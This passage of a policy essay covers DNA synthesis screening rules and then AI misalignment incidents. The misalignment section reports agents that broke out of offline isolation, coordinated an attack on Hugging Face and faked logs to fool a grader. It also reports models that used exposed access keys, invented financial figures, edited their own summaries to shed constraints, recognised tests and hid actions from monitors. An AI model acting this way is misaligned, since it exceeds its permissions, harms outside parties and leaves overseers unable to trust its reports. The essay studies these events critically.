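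These judgements don't contradict the laboratory trial, which tested older models on beginners. The judgements are weaker evidence in one respect, because Anthropic was assessing its own products and had a commercial reason to find them safe enough to release. But if it is right, preventing biological misuse now depends partly on how well its filters work, and those filters don't stop misuse of open-weight models.

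### How DNA screening works

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and mails it back. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, describes how a supplier can check an order first. The supplier compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

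Screening works the same way whichever AI model the customer used, if any, so it could stop someone whose instructions came from an open model that no American law covers. But it costs money, delays some orders and occasionally turns a customer away, so a supplier that skips it can undercut the others. Many large suppliers screen voluntarily through an industry consortium. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* cites the consortium's 2017 estimate that its members had 80% of the world's commercial capacity.

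AI also makes the sequence check less reliable, because a model can redesign a protein so that it looks unfamiliar but may still work. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that some AI-redesigned sequences could get past screening software in computer tests. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that the researchers had not shown the designs to be dangerous, and that the software's makers released fixes before the study was published. These fixes need continued funding, as with any other security software.

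### American policy from 2024 to 2026

Concern about synthetic DNA is much older than the fights over frontier AI. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts with the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 and describes what followed as a series of reactions by companies and the government. According to CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO Screening DNA Synthesis and Biorisk*, biosecurity experts recommended mandatory screening for decades, but it stayed voluntary until President Biden addressed it in his October 2023 executive order on AI.

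The result was ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which the White House science office released in April 2024. It required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders. According to a summary by Rutgers University, the suppliers' duties began on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

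The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Suppliers had little help preparing for changes in the meantime. On 2 October, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that a standard due to begin on 13 October would require them to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. The government had not yet issued the guidance it had promised.

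The new policy is considerably stricter than the old one.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from approved suppliers | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same |
| How suppliers show that they comply | They publish a statement | They obtain certification and use screening software that the standards agency NIST has verified |
| How long suppliers keep records | At least three years | At least eight years |
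| Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory | Rules for selling them | New machines must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |

Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so administrators have a strong reason to check purchases. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

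Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the rules would make misuse harder, but pointed out that they cover only researchers with federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the DNA-making machines already in laboratories, which the rules encourage but do not require manufacturers to buy back. She also wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would help in any pandemic.

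The most obvious gap is privately funded buyers, and it matters because an attacker is unlikely to have federal funding. A company that serves both federally and privately funded customers may screen everyone to avoid running two systems, but a company that sells only to private customers doesn't have that reason to screen.

### The bills that would cover everyone

Congress could close that gap. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced S. 3741, which would direct the Commerce Department to make DNA suppliers screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, joined him. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. In November NTI was asking Congress to merge the two bills and pass the combined bill early in 2027, so neither was close to becoming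 law.

Industry opposition does not explain this. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, security experts and former White House officials published a call for mandatory screening on the evening of 3 June. The signatories also included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Less than a day later, Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act, and much of Washington's AI debate moved to preemption.

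There is also a smaller dispute over state regulation of DNA screening. California's AB 1864 would require screening within the state. Gammack praises California for acting but fears a patchwork of state rules, much as AI companies do. However, Gammack wants Congress to replace the patchwork with binding duties, which the 2025 moratorium did not offer.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain and the EU are moving in the same direction. Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening faster than diplomacy, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the United States. That would work much better if the rules covered the whole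 American market.

Britain has also put new money into preventing biological misuse. Its AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to speed up research on medicines and vaccines, and will try to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Much of that may go to medicine, so it is unclear how much will go towards preventing misuse.

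### Design tools that the AI laws can miss

Frontier AI laws mostly apply to models trained with huge amounts of computing power, or to companies with very large revenues. *Biological design tools* often meet neither condition. These AI models are trained on data such as DNA sequences or protein structures, and they propose new molecules or whole genomes.

In August 2026, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that the AI models Evo 1 and Evo 2 had helped design 16 working viruses. NPR's *Researchers have successfully used AI to create brand new viruses* (2026) described this as a first. The viruses infect only bacteria and could lead to new treatments. But the experiment shows that AI can help design a complete virus, and that a model capable of this doesn't have to come from a large technology company.

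General-purpose models need enormous amounts of data and computing, but a fairly small model can do impressive work in biology if it trains on detailed biological data. Training such a model could take far fewer operations than the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act. A university laboratory is also unlikely to reach the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion minimum for AI spending. Including biological weapons in the definition of catastrophic risk has no effect on developers the law does not cover.

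Biden's 2023 executive order gave legislators an example of how to cover biological models trained with less compute. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. SB 1047 borrowed the 10^26 threshold but left out the lower one for biological models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

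There are good reasons not to treat every design tool like a frontier model. Many come from academic groups that could not afford yearly audits, and the tools usually take more expertise to use than a chatbot. Someone also has to make the designed molecule, and DNA screening may catch it at that stage. The White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk biology calls for monitoring AI dangers, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy makes researchers, their institutions and their funders responsible for reporting on risky work, so it can cover laboratories that the AI bills miss. RAND has nevertheless noted that much of the concern about AI and biology centres on language models.

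### Politics or ordinary delay

The fight over frontier AI rules is a poor explanation for the slow progress on DNA screening. Screening was voluntary for two decades before anyone proposed SB 1047. Screening also has bipartisan support, which frontier safety bills lack. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* calls such agreement rare in today's politics and notes that Trump's AI Action Plan also endorsed screening.

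Concern about AI probably sped things up. Biden's framework came out of an AI order, and the heads of AI companies signed the June letter. Some advocacy also took place with little publicity. ARI left pathogens out of its advertisements against Trahan, but almost a year earlier its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) had given the White House detailed advice on screening.

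Party politics did play a part through the change of president. ARI warned in July 2025 that policy could swing back and forth between administrations unless Congress put DNA screening into law, and this had already begun. Trump's order of May 2025 was mainly about risky virus research, which has divided the parties since Covid, but it also unsettled the screening rules just as they were taking effect. The long wait for a replacement looks more like administrative delay than party politics, since the White House set the deadline itself and missed it by 15 months, though there is no public explanation for the delay.

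The causes are harder to separate in Congress. Hopkins lists gridlock among the obstacles to screening legislation. Arguments about preemption may have added to that gridlock by taking up members' time, but there is no published evidence that a screening bill lost a hearing or a vote because of them.

The policy's success now depends on staff and money. NIST must write the standards, test the screening software and try to expose failures by suppliers, but its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubted that the money would come in time. CISA had the same problem with the June order on cyber defence.

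Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped pay for the laboratory trial. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also consider secure DNA-making machines necessary for their strategy, but as far as they could tell, nobody was working on those machines full-time.

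## What happened to misalignment

Misalignment is harder to address politically than either kind of misuse, partly because there may be nobody to arrest. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced a break-in, which OpenAI traced four days later to its own AI agents. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Legislators can still blame the developer, as Senator Hawley did in his questions to OpenAI, but they then rely mainly on the company they are blaming for evidence of what happened.

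No American agency is responsible for misalignment. The FBI and CISA handle hackers, and research funders can withdraw money from a laboratory that buys unscreened DNA. The Commerce Department's testing centre comes closest, but it did not name loss of control among the priorities it announced in 2025. The evidence for misalignment is also easy to dispute, because much of it comes from artificial tests, where a model may behave badly because of something odd about the test.

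### What the agents did in July

OpenAI was testing what several of its models could do on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. It ran them as *agents*, which can use software and take actions for days at a time. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone without internet access, but some found ways to go online and leave messages for one another.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three work for METR and for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and investigated at OpenAI's invitation.

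The incident seems to have started with impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Many agents had already worked out the answers they needed to submit, but their messages show that they expected an automatic grader to check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

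Models like these generate text as they work through a problem, and investigators can read it afterwards. Agents described the attack in that text as unauthorised or unethical, then took part anyway. Of 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from copying private data.

Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All of these looked like small trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling the grader, not people.

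About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, although OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking for the test.

### Misalignment or a badly built test

OpenAI's accounts support both explanations. OpenAI called the behaviour misaligned and the incident a "warning shot". But in a technical report published the same day, it described "an outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents happened to coincide.

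The set-up had many flaws. The agents ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products. In an evaluation that OpenAI built afterwards, those instructions and the software around the model could make attacks on outside systems more than a hundred times rarer. OpenAI also did not run its system for monitoring models' reasoning on these tests. The company says this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but that estimate may benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

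Staff had also missed earlier signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one team saw agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Many security specialists would see this as an incident response failure, the view reflected in the headline of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

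These failures explain why nobody stopped the agents in time, but they don't fully explain why so many agents went ahead with something they had described as unauthorised in their own reasoning. Training may be part of the reason. OpenAI found that a training run behind the research model had rewarded similar cheating. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on.

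A faulty set-up can therefore cause misalignment. A model rewarded in training for getting around obstacles may also do so where nobody wants it to, and that is misaligned behaviour no matter who made the mistake. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. For anyone writing rules, it matters more whether models also behave this way outside a badly built hacking test.

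### Signs of the same behaviour elsewhere

On 16 September OpenAI described six more incidents, some of which arose during ordinary work. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that had to find earnings figures. It searched for exposed access keys and used them without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up and presented them as real. Another model edited the summaries it relied on to continue its work so that it could disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI warned that these cases do not show how often misalignment occurs.

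Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have disclosed similar incidents, each months after it happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. So the problem is probably not limited to OpenAI. But there is no industry standard for what a company must disclose, so a company that reports more incidents may only be looking harder for them.

Britain's AI Security Institute gave several OpenAI models simulated security work and counted how often they carried out an unrequested attack by tampering with software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set of runs, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs, Astra attacked even though its instructions put everything not listed off limits.

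The institute had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it noted that Astra may sometimes have recognised the simulation. Such *test awareness* can make a model look more dangerous than it is, if it attacks a target because it thinks the target is fake, or safer than it is, if it behaves well because it recognises a safety test. OpenAI now advises developers to track how often their models recognise tests and to set limits beyond which work must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

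GPT-6.1 Astra is more relevant to everyday use because OpenAI had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. The company shelved that release in late September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised task without checking first.

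The same model had improved in another way, because it was less likely to give up on difficult work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. Customers will pay for a model that keeps trying, but persistence also kept the July agents working on tasks they could not solve. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to train for persistence, even though it makes this kind of misalignment worse.

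### Whether the risk is overstated

A sceptic can accept all these findings. The July agents lacked protections that customers' agents have, and they spent days pursuing a test score that the attack could not improve. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the breach, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). He thought it was exploring what it could do and being fairly cautious. If so, the agents were badly supervised software, and companies can fix the problem with better tests and ordinary security. Trump, Jensen Huang and David Sacks argue that the industry needs no new laws to make its technology safe.

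The reply is that the damage did not depend on malice. Hugging Face had to deal with the same intrusion whether the agents were seeking power or trying to pass a test. Safeguards that make an attack a hundred times rarer are valuable, but a company whose customers run millions of tasks could still see many attacks. Cotra, one of the investigators, gave a much more alarmed personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), calling the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last one people will get. It might be the last because these agents left a long written record, and more capable ones might not.

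The incidents are good evidence that capable models will sometimes break rules they can recognise in order to finish a task. They are much weaker evidence that models have lasting aims of their own, which many warnings about extinction assume. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the July agents would have done something worse under different circumstances.

### Who was paying attention before July

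Researchers had worked on the problem for years. About a decade ago, OpenAI published the example of a game-playing agent that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to collect the same targets over and over because that earned more points. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. By mid-2026, OpenAI was monitoring the reasoning of many of its models in training and most of its internal coding agents. But it had not extended the monitoring to the hacking tests, where it was most needed.

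Legislators had thought much less about misalignment. California's SB 53 covered loss of control, but very few federal documents discussed misalignment in detail, and most activity in Congress came after OpenAI's disclosure.

Staff from several laboratories responded first. On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, they published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

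The open letter asked for something more modest than an immediate slowdown, which may be why companies could support it. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an endorsement from OpenAI, which expected that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Some coverage made the letter sound like a demand to slow down at once, including the headline of CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

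Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains in its title why the staff turned to the government. Every company might prefer that they all slow down, but any that slows down alone risks losing ground to the others. Congress could change that by binding all American developers at once, though not Chinese ones.

### The training pauses

OpenAI did slow down alone, at least briefly. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that by 18 August the company had paused part of its frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company also locked away the research model behind most of the July attack.

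Misalignment was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. The two dangers are hard to separate in practice because a model that ignores its limits does more damage if it is good at breaking into computers, and stronger isolation helps with both.

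A second pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September, an agent in training that OpenAI meant to keep offline reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, Mint reports, whereas in July the agents had been active for 11 days before OpenAI began to uncover what they were doing. The closer monitoring clearly helped, but staff still took about two and a half hours to stop the run. In August, OpenAI had said that for the most severe alerts it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Either this alert did not count as one of the most severe, or the rule did not work as intended.

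OpenAI then stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted less than two weeks, so it is weak evidence of whether a company would accept a delay long enough to let a rival overtake it.

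### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed a more lasting change in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

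A safety case begins with a claim, for example that agents in a training run cannot reach the internet. The developer then sets out the evidence, such as failed attempts by other agents to get out, and explains why it is enough. The developer must therefore show that a run is safe, whereas a reporting law mostly applies after something has gone wrong.

OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They recommend removing tasks that reward cheating, keeping records that agents cannot alter, and pausing a run automatically when a monitor detects serious trouble. They also advise against showing a model's reasoning to automatic graders. If training punishes a model for writing that it intends to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing it down, which would leave monitors with less evidence.

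Requiring a safety case before training would have been relevant to the July incident, since the research model learned some of its bad habits during training. But a model gains abilities during the run that the case is supposed to justify, so evidence from the start of the run can be out of date before it ends. OpenAI recommends repeating break-out tests on versions of the model from different points in training. It admits that safety cases for AI are not yet as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, and calls them an "aspirational north star".

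By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company's own advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In nuclear power, by contrast, an outside regulator can usually reject an operator's safety case.

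### What outsiders still cannot check

Companies use their models for research and programming long before the public gets them, and rules written around a product's release can miss this use. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 with California's and the EU's laws in mind. The framework applied the company's risk process to models deployed externally and only "in some cases" to those deployed internally. A research model taking a test might not have counted as deployed. The September guidelines also leave out internal use. OpenAI says it now monitors all internal use that involves tools, but this is its own policy, which it could change.

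The July investigation shows how much outsiders depend on a developer even when it cooperates. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The investigators spent six days on site and could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what the report acknowledged.

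The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Some of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They used about $400,000 of computing credit that OpenAI provided for free. A university or a state attorney general would struggle to repeat the analysis without the company's help.

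That sum is one of the few public figures for the cost of studying misalignment. Companies rarely report spending on alignment research separately. In its August account, OpenAI mentioned redirected staff and more computing for monitoring but gave no budget or headcount. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether spending on this work grew faster after July than spending on more capable models.

According to The Decoder, METR has called for deeper investigations, which could take weeks or months, to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's fixes address the cause. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and suggested that Congress should require it if companies won't offer it.

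Such access was still needed in late October. METR and Redwood reported that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.
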